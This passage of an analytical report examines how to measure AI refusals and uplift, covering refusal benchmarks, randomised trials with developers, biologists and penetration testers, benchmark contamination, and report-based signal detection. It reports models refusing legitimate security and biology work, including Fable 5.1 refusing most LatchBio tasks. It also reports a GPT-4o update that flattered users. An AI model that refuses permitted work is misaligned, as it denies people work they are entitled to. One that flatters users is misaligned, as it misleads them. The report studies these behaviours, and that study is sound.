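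Neither version counts a refused dual-use prompt as a mistake. If all the dual-use prompts were legitimate, the false-positive rate would be the average of the benign and dual-use refusal rates. The true-positive rate would still come from the 15 harmful prompts. J would then be about 0.86 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.69 for GLM-5, 0.58 for Grok 4.20 and 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Grok would lose first place. Probably only some of the dual-use prompts are legitimate, and biologists would have to judge each one separately to determine which.

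The refusal rates in RefusalBench are useful to a laboratory choosing a model for similar work, whatever one thinks of dual-use research. The benchmark's ranking of how well models separate good requests from bad ones, however, depends on an answer key that people could reasonably dispute.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes an index that covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which leaves out disputed cases. The index combines versions of four public tests, FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, with Artificial Analysis' own test, which uses common techniques for getting round refusals. It launched on 1 December with 56 models.

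The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests of the same kind that it answers. Correct refusals count for more because the harms are severe, and how much more can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. B wins by 91.7 to 89.3 if refusals count double, but A wins by 91.8 to 91.3 if they count triple. A model that refused everything would score 67 under the first weighting and 75 under the second, so a fairly high score does not guarantee that a model is useful.

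Scale Labs, which runs FORTRESS, pairs every adversarial prompt with a benign one and reports separate scores for risk and over-refusal, so readers can decide how much weight to give each. A security team could look mainly at over-refusal, while a company with a public chatbot might care more about risk.

Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their makers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without a separate safety classifier, to reproduce what a motivated attacker would encounter. This is a sensible way to measure misuse, because an attacker who downloads a model has no reason to add a classifier. It also matches the set-up in the July case. But it compares one maker's model and classifier with another maker's model alone, so a lower score for an open-weight model doesn't show that its training was worse.

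The index can't settle the defenders' complaint, because the disputed requests can serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. An investigator and an attacker may both submit the same malicious code and ask what it does. *FORTRESS* (2025) makes a similar point about chemistry, where the knowledge behind a harmful agent may also be used for protection or teaching. The index leaves out such requests so that each one it includes has a clear right answer. A model could therefore refuse every harmful request in the index, answer every harmless one, and still refuse a defender's request about an attack log.

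### Tests closer to defensive work

A current test for defenders would need both legitimate requests from defenders and similar requests from attackers, but recent security tests tend to include only one kind or measure something else. The cyber defence competition study used only legitimate prompts, so it gives a false-positive rate but no J, and its models date from 2024. Arena's test of agents has only harmful requests and so far covers only open-weight models, which complied with 11.6% of the requests about cyberattacks and 18.9% of those about fraud. Subtracting one study's rate from the other's would not give a meaningful J, because the requests, models and graders all differ.

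Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index (2026), launched in September, is more recent and does concern defence. It combines three benchmarks of how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities, so it measures success at the task. A refusal and an incorrect fix would presumably both lower the score, but a team would want to know which had occurred, because better access might prevent refusals but wouldn't make incorrect fixes less likely.

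The missing test would also need a principled way to decide which requests a model should refuse. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that banning whole topics restricts legitimate defenders too much and is easy to evade by disguising a request or splitting it up. They propose judging the technical content of a request on five points: how much it contributes to an attack, how dangerous that attack is, how complex the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. They leave out the user's stated intent, since anyone can claim to be a defender.

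Hugging Face's work would probably do well on most of these. Putting an intruder's actions in order adds little to an attack that has already happened, helps the victim a great deal, and is a normal part of incident response. Repairing a broken exploit found in the same log would contribute much more to a future attack. The framework could therefore support different decisions about two requests containing the same malicious code. But it doesn't set the weights, so a company that weighs attack risk more heavily than defensive benefit could still refuse both.

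### Why most blocks can be mistaken

Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Its J is 0.93, higher than any model achieved on RefusalBench's main measure. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so about 95% of its 2,093 blocks are mistakes.

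This happens because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. If one request in ten were harmful, the same filter would block 9,500 harmful requests and 1,800 harmless ones, so 16% of its blocks would be mistaken. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, the filter's false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1% for half of its blocks to be correct, assuming it missed no more harmful requests than before.

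Even a good filter will therefore produce stories of wrongful refusal. A service that handles a million requests a day would wrongly block almost 20,000 of them, so one such story is almost no evidence that the filter is bad. The roughly 950 harmful requests it stopped each day would produce hardly any stories, because attackers seldom complain in public.

Whether the filter is too strict depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so the high share of mistaken blocks is not enough to show that it is. Let *D* be the average harm from blocking a harmless request, and *H* the average harm from letting a harmful one through. Per 100,000 requests, the filter prevents 95*H* of harm and causes 1,998*D*, so it is better than no filter if *H* is more than about 21 times *D*.

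A filter can be better than nothing and still have the wrong threshold. Suppose the provider could loosen it to block 90% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Per 100,000 requests, the looser setting would let through five more harmful requests and avoid about 1,500 mistaken blocks. It is better unless *H* is more than about 300 times *D*. If *H* is 100 times *D*, the provider should keep the filter but loosen it. If *H* is 1,000 times *D*, the stricter setting is right, even though 95% of its blocks are mistakes.

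J can't be used to make this choice, because it fixes in advance how bad a missed attacker is relative to a blocked user. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests, a percentage point of the true-positive rate is one request and a percentage point of the false-positive rate is 999. J gives the two points equal weight, so one missed attacker counts as much as 999 blocked users. The stricter filter therefore scores higher, at 0.93 against 0.895, however harmful each kind of error actually is.

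Blocking someone's idle question does almost no harm, but blocking an investigator who is responding to a break-in may do a great deal. Harmful requests should also be much rarer among customers whose identity the provider has checked. Both are reasons to use a looser threshold for verified defenders than for the public, as the analyst Shrenik Kothari suggested in July. How much looser depends on *H*, the harm that the model's answer would add to what an attacker could do without it.

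## Measuring what a model adds to the work

*Uplift* is the difference in results between people or systems working with a model and comparable ones working without it, or with another model. It matters for defenders as much as for attackers. A refusal test can't measure uplift, because a model can answer every request and still leave the user no better off.

We can't measure what a model adds to the work from a single story either. Hugging Face knows how its investigation went with GLM-5.2, but the same people can't forget what they learned from the log and repeat the investigation with another model or with none. Researchers deal with this problem by comparing groups.

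### How a randomised trial works

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who works with the model. Suppose forty investigators receive the same attack log, and a random draw assigns GLM-5.2 to twenty of them and no model to the other twenty. The two groups will differ in skill only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how much difference luck is likely to make. Outside a trial, people choose their own models and often turn to a second one because the first has failed, which distorts the comparison.

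A study can also randomise tasks instead of people. Each investigator would then analyse some logs with the model and others without it, so differences in skill between investigators would largely cancel out. But investigators may carry habits from one condition into the other.

The group without the model is called the comparison arm. Investigators without a model normally still have search engines and their usual tools, so a trial that took these away would exaggerate the uplift.

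The organisers should fix the outcome before the trial starts, for example the share of stolen credentials that an investigator finds within six hours. Otherwise they could measure speed, accuracy and satisfaction and then report whichever favoured the model. The choice of outcome matters even when nobody is trying to favour the model. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, note that earlier studies of real programming work found gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes. AI tools can raise all three by making code wordier or splitting a job into smaller pieces, without anyone getting more done.

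Graders should not know which arm of the trial each result came from. Participants will almost always know whether they have a model, but in a trial of two models the organisers can hide the models' names from them, although a notice that a request was blocked might reveal which model they have. Such trials can go wrong in many other ways, and Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) wrote 33 guidelines for them, drawing on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

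Most published trials compare work done with a model to work done without one. Such a trial could show that GLM-5.2 helps investigators, but the story people told in July was that one model succeeded where another had failed. Testing that claim requires a trial with GLM-5.2 in one arm and Claude in the other.

Comparing each model with no model and then comparing the two results is a poor substitute for comparing the models directly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study with an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. The ratio of the two suggests that Opus helped about 1.5 times as much, but it combines the errors in both figures, and the size of those errors is hard to judge because the study's statistics were only descriptive.

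### METR's trials with software developers

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Each developer listed real tasks, which took two hours on average, from a project they regularly worked on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the developer had made these forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

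The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

The developers reported their own working times and knew when they were using AI, which could have biased their reports. But they thought AI was making them faster, so any bias would probably have hidden some of the slowdown. The raw difference in working time between the two sets of tasks was 34%. The published figure of 19% is lower because it adjusts for the AI tasks being slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers made before the coin toss.

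The result applies to a narrow group. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both facts contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against concluding that AI slows programmers in general.

The gap between the time people felt they had saved and the time they lost matters more for judging anecdotes. An experienced developer from this trial who honestly told a friend that AI had saved a fifth of the time would have been wrong. Hugging Face's "hours instead of days" is also an estimate by people who used the tool, with no comparison group. METR's developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80). An error of that size would reduce a fourfold speedup to about 2.7-fold, so Hugging Face very probably did save time. But if someone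 says that a model made them 20% faster, it may have made them slower.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now appeared to save time. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use it (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). The slowdown had apparently disappeared, although both intervals include no change.

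METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while waiting, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

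A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer holds back 30 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find a saving of about 7%.

A survey avoids the problem because nobody has to give up their tools, but it brings back the gap between perceived and measured speed. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower figures for the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people can work much faster on tasks that aren't worth much. METR's own staff gave the lowest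 estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed that value increased ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

METR's latest trial compares two models, so no one has to work without AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, to make a program for training a model run faster, and eight hours of their own active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

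This is the kind of design needed to test a story about one model beating another. Because everyone does the same task, the developers also can't hold tasks back. But a single task can't show how the models compare on other work. Fable 5 is one of the models that refused much of Hugging Face's log, so the pilot also shows that a model can refuse some work and still help a great deal with work its safeguards don't block.

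A model may speed up everyday work less than it speeds up a fixed task. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control directive made Fable 5 unavailable to all customers until 1 July, and *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension as a natural experiment. It tracks the share of Fable 5 users' proposed code changes that projects accepted before, during and after the suspension, and subtracts the change over the same period among developers who never used the model. For example, if acceptance fell by four percentage points among Fable 5 users and two among the others, the estimated effect of losing the model would be a drop of two points. The paper concludes that the higher-scoring models did not get more work done.

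That doesn't contradict METR's pilot. Someone with a better model may attempt harder changes, or finish sooner and do something else, and the share of accepted changes would stay the same. The study also covers eight upgrades from one Claude model to a newer one, but the developers chose when to switch, so it reports those results only as associations.

Without a comparison group, the estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times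 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily choose between those figures.

### Trials with novices in biology

Uplift trials in biology are mainly about misuse, and test whether a model would help someone with little training do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question to involve real laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025.

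Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

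Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval rules out a very large benefit on this measure, but the models could still have doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. People who had a model did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by statistically significant margins, and tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one analysis and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

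Participants' opinions moved in the opposite direction from those in METR's first trial. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Participants could switch freely among the three companies' models, so the trial can't show which was best.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a November reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that poor planning was another cause of the main result, which many people read as evidence that text can't replace hands-on skill. One task included a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model arm as having got this step right, and only 12 of them finished the task, which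 suggested that the others had failed at the laboratory work. But their notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 in 29), instead of 21% (12 in 56).

The models had often given wrong advice at the planning step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. The 29 may have been more able than the others, so 41% is probably too optimistic for the whole group. Even so, the trial is now weaker evidence that models can't help novices.

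Computer-based tasks show much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose to about 3.5 times its original level. On one test that required long written answers, people with models scored slightly lower than people without them (0.534 against 0.582), a difference small enough to be chance. We can therefore learn little about how a novice would do in a laboratory from a story about that novice answering difficult questions with a model's help.

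### Trials in cyber defence

*Beyond Automation* (November 2026) describes a randomised experiment on penetration testing, in which an organisation pays people to attack its systems and find weaknesses before real attackers do. The researchers recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of this work. They then randomly chose who in each pair could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other person could not use any language model. Two security experts independently rated the severity of 128 findings, and a third reviewed their disagreements.

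The researchers also let the same tool and model work alone on the same network with the same budget, but the model failed to get into any of the internal machines. This was one model in one set-up, and stronger models may get further. The test also didn't measure how much the model helps a person, who may be able to get past the step where the model gets stuck. Someone who reports that "the AI couldn't do it" may have tested the model alone when they needed an assistant.

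*Helpful or Harmful?* (June 2026) describes a protocol for testing how well people repair security flaws with and without a model. Its hypothesis, stated in advance, is that people using a model will work faster and find it helpful but produce less secure repairs. The protocol therefore measures time, performance on security tests and perceived helpfulness separately. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could sincerely report that a model had helped fix a flaw in half the time, and only later testing would show that the flaw was still there.

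Both designs compare a model with no model, so neither can show whether GLM-5.2 or Claude is more useful to a defender. To test that, organisers could use intrusions that companies have already investigated, because the graders would know which credentials the attacker took. They would randomly assign each investigator to one of the two models, and would have to decide in advance what to do when a model refuses.

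### Counting refusals

Suppose model A refuses 30% of tasks and completes 80% of those it accepts, while model B refuses none and completes 65%. For every 100 tasks, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks accepted | 70 | 100 |
| Tasks completed | 56 | 65 |
| Success on accepted tasks | 80% | 65% |
| Success on all tasks | 56% | 65% |

B is the better choice as deployed because it gets more of the work done, although A has the higher success rate when it answers. Someone could honestly argue for either model by quoting only one of the last two rows, so a fair report includes both rows and the number of refusals.

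Even then, A's 80% and B's 65% come from different sets of tasks, and the ones A refused may have been harder or easier than the rest. Suppose they were much harder, and B completed only 5 of those 30. B must then have completed 60 of the 70 tasks that A accepted, while A completed 56, so B did better on those tasks even though A's success rate was 15 points higher. To compare skill, the tester should look only at the tasks that both models accepted. A's ability on the refused tasks would still be unknown. If A had tried all 100, it might have completed anywhere from 56 to 86.

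LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran into this problem when it ran its own benchmarks on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 the day the model was released. On one of them, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Even if all seven answers had been right, the model's true success rate on tasks of that kind could have been as low as 65%. The refusals also varied by subject, with the model nearly always refusing work on dangerous germs but never refusing tasks about laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish. LatchBio concluded that it could not easily quantify the difference between Fable 5.1 and the older Opus 5, and described individual tasks instead.

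How often the model refused also depended on the software LatchBio used to run it. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with a tool called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. A tester therefore has to decide how to count a job that stops partway. If the user can't use the partial result, the job should count as a failure.

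When a model refuses a task, the user can turn to another model, and LatchBio recommends setting one up in advance. If the user passes A's 30 refused tasks to B, and B completes 20 of them, the two models together complete 76, more than B alone. But if the refused tasks are the hard ones and B completes only 5 of them, the total is 61, fewer than if B had been used for everything. The pair beats B alone only if A is better than B on the tasks that A accepts. A team that can use both models therefore needs that comparison more than either model's overall score.

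Trials with people have a similar problem when participants leave. In the biology trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants assigned a model succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among those who stayed, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Counting everyone is usually safer, because people may leave for reasons related to the tool they were given.

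Whether to leave the safeguards on depends on the purpose of the trial. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off, which suits a study of misuse but would not suit a buyer's trial.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose that model A really completes 70% of tasks of some kind and model B 60%. A tester wants an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result, at the usual 5% level, if the gap is real. Statisticians call this 80% power. If each model gets different tasks, the number needed for each is roughly

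(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.7 − 0.6)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the variance of a single result from A plus the variance of a single result from B, which comes to 0.45, and the denominator is the square of the gap. The formula gives 353 tasks per model. A slightly more exact one gives 356, so the tester needs about 355 per model, or 710 in all.

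Giving both models the same tasks can reduce this number considerably. Suppose that only A succeeds on 15% of tasks, only B succeeds on 5%, and both succeed or both fail on the rest. The gap is still ten points. If each task is scored 1 when only A succeeds, −1 when only B does, and 0 otherwise, the scores have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10², or 0.19. Replacing 0.45 with 0.19 gives 149 tasks, and the more exact formula gives about 155. The tester would expect only one model to succeed on about 31 of those tasks, A on 23 and B on 8.

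Pairing helps because tasks differ in difficulty. When the models get separate sets, one may do better because its tasks were easier, and the trial must be large enough to average this out. When they share tasks, an easy one that both complete or a hard one that both fail favours neither. The benefit depends on the same tasks being hard for both models. If their successes were independent, only A would succeed on 28% of tasks and only B on 18%, the variance would be 0.45 again, and the only benefit of sharing tasks would be needing to find fewer of them.

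People can't do the same task twice without remembering it, which is why *Beyond Automation* matched different people and Becker and colleagues gave each developer some tasks with AI allowed and some without it. A model that starts a new conversation has no memory of the last attempt, so it is much easier to compare paired attempts at the same task when testing models alone.

The number of tasks needed rises quickly as the gap between the models shrinks. Distinguishing a model that succeeds on 70% of tasks from one that succeeds on 65% takes nearly 1,400 separate tasks for each model. Detecting a given relative improvement also takes a larger sample when success is rare. By the same formula, detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate in the biology trial would have taken about 320 people in each arm, and the trial had 77 and 76.

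A large difference between models takes far less data to detect than a small one. Ten or twenty independent requests to each model could reveal a dramatic difference in refusals, but detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy would take logs from well over a hundred intrusions. The logs need to come from separate intrusions because passages from the same log are not independent tasks.

### Cost, delay and replaced models

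The first trial of developers used 246 tasks of about two hours each and paid $150 an hour, so participants' pay alone came to about $74,000. The biology trial offered its participants almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time. METR expects such trials to become more expensive because, as AI improves, people need more extra time to do the same tasks without it. Spending less can also make a trial less reliable, as the cut in pay probably did in METR's second trial.

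Luca Righetti, a senior author on the biology trial, thinks a shortage of talented people, especially those who can organise a trial well, is a bigger obstacle than money. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which he wrote, recommends building dedicated teams. Comparing two models on fixed tasks with known answers is much cheaper than a trial with people. With 155 shared tasks, it takes 310 runs and someone to grade them. This can test whether one model is more accurate than the other, but it can't show how much a person would gain from either.

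Delay is harder to avoid. The Center for Global Development, a research institute that studies poverty and aid, warns that a trial can take two years or more from planning to results, and that the AI model may no longer be available by then. The biology trial was fairly quick, but its results still appeared six months after the laboratory work ended. Righetti accepts that careful trials don't fit companies' release schedules, and proposes running them as a separate series, ideally one every six months.

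METR's trials show that the worry about outdated results is justified. A manager who banned AI tools in early 2026 because of the 19% slowdown would have been relying on a result that METR no longer thought described current tools. But people would not know that the effect had changed if METR had not measured it once and then tried to measure it again.

A trial's comparison arm also stays useful longer than the model tested. Righetti points out, in the version of his note published by METR (2026), that people had disagreed widely about how much novices could do without AI, and that the trial supplied a figure. He adds that the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. Later researchers can compare new results with that figure, but they should still recruit their own comparison arm because their participants may differ in ability. They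 can also reuse the records, as Rodriguez and colleagues did to work out which of the old models' mistakes had held people back.

The choice of model can also reduce the problem. A trial of GLM-5.2 on a team's own machines stays current as long as the team keeps that copy, whereas Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 since Hugging Face's investigation.

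## What stories catch that tests miss, and how to act on one

Controlled trials measure what their designers thought to measure, and the results often come out after newer models have replaced the ones tested. Stories come from ordinary work, where people use models in ways no tester planned, and they can spread within hours of a failure. Between August 2025 and April 2026, Claude users twice noticed faults that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

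### Complaints that turned out to be right

In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become worse at its job. By 14 April the complaints had reached the press, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, wrote that they came from some of the company's most prolific users. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to three changes:

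- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug. When a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it went on deleting it at every later turn. The model kept forgetting why it had done things.
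- On 16 April it told the model to write less. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later included one on which scores fell by 3%. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

At first, Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problems in their own work or in tests. The second fault shows why, since it appeared only after an hour's pause in a session, and a test that opens a fresh session for every task would never trigger it. Anthropic said that users who sent in specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

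Anthropic's tests had also missed the faults of the previous summer, partly because, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer may therefore miss a mistake that a person watching the work sees.

In both episodes the users were right that something had gone wrong, but their reports were little help in identifying what. The three changes in 2026 affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Customers who used Claude through the API were not affected, and a story that "Claude has got worse" would have misled them.

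Even a vague impression can be worth following up. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway, began withdrawing it three days later, and called the release "the wrong call". The testers had not identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it.

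We know about these cases because the complaints proved correct. Companies seldom report a tester's hunch that came to nothing, or a month of complaints with no fault behind them. The three episodes therefore show that stories can catch what tests miss, but not how often.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also be wrong about the things they do measure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. Companies used the results to advertise new models until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had helped create the set, stopped reporting its scores.

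OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tests reject correct solutions. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set). One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed.

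The second reason is that some of the answers were in the models' training data. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, while the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Memorized answers could therefore explain much of the apparent progress.

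OpenAI had something to gain from retiring this benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI used its own model as the first example of contamination, and others have found faults too. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it had earlier put the error rate at only 5% to 10%. The tests can also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected many of the code changes that passed.

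In February OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer set's tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score 70%. The best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. Some models had also copied answers from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

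None of this makes anecdotes more reliable. A model reported to have fixed a difficult bug may have memorised the fix, or written one that a maintainer would reject, and nobody will audit the report. Engineers could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because the problems, tests and attempted solutions were on record.

The decline of these benchmarks justifies less confidence in small differences in scores. A two-point lead means little when 16% of the problems are faulty. The decline also suggests reading individual failures when a good score conflicts with several detailed complaints. That is how the engineers discovered that the "get_annotation" failure was the test's fault, not the model's.

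### How medicine turns reports into evidence

Drug regulators collect anecdotes through *spontaneous reporting*, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers report cases where they suspect a medicine caused harm. Regulators treat a cluster of these reports as a *signal*, a reason to investigate, and then run studies that can measure the risk.

The American vaccine RotaShield shows the whole sequence. It protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, and went on sale in 1998. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a condition in which part of the bowel folds into the next part and blocks it. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), compared these reports with the number of cases expected by chance. Doctors had given about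 1.5 million doses, and counting one week after each dose gives about 29,000 infant-years. At the normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, about 15 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose even if the vaccine were harmless. Only 12 of the 15 reported cases had begun that soon.

The count therefore looked normal, but doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number could have been much higher. In early data from a Californian health plan, infants had 5.7 times the usual risk in the week after a dose, although with so few cases the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 50. The CDC called the evidence inconclusive but still recommended postponing the vaccine. Rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, and better data would arrive within several months, so waiting would do little harm.

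The follow-up confirmed the signal. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age from the same hospitals. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the investigations concluded that the risk was 20 to 30 times normal in the two weeks after the first dose, which meant one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

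For RotaShield, the CDC had an estimate of how many doses infants had received. When analysts have no such figure, they can compare reports with other reports. Suppose that a public database holds 2,100 complaints about AI models:

| | Blocked security work | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 270 |
| All other models | 60 | 1,740 |

Model X received one complaint about blocked work for every 9 about something else, and the other models received one for every 29. The *reporting odds ratio* is 29 divided by 9, or 3.2. To get a 95% interval, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/270 + 1/60 + 1/1,740), and converts the results back, as *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* sets out for drugs. This gives an interval of 2.0 to 5.1. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous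 reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual threshold for a signal as at least three reports and a lower limit above 1. Model X easily meets both conditions, with 30 reports and a lower limit of 2.0.

The ratio of 3.2 depends partly on how many other complaints model X receives, so it doesn't show that the model refuses security work 3.2 times as often. If its maker fixed half of its other faults and the 270 other complaints fell to 135, the ratio would double to 6.4 even though the model refused just as often as before. Publicity can also raise the ratio without any change in the model. Cutroneo and colleagues use the term *notoriety bias* for people reporting more cases of a problem after a warning or news story about it. Complaints about Claude blocking security work probably rose after 16 July 2026, whether or not the blocks increased. Analysts can check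 for this bias by comparing the ratio before and after the story.

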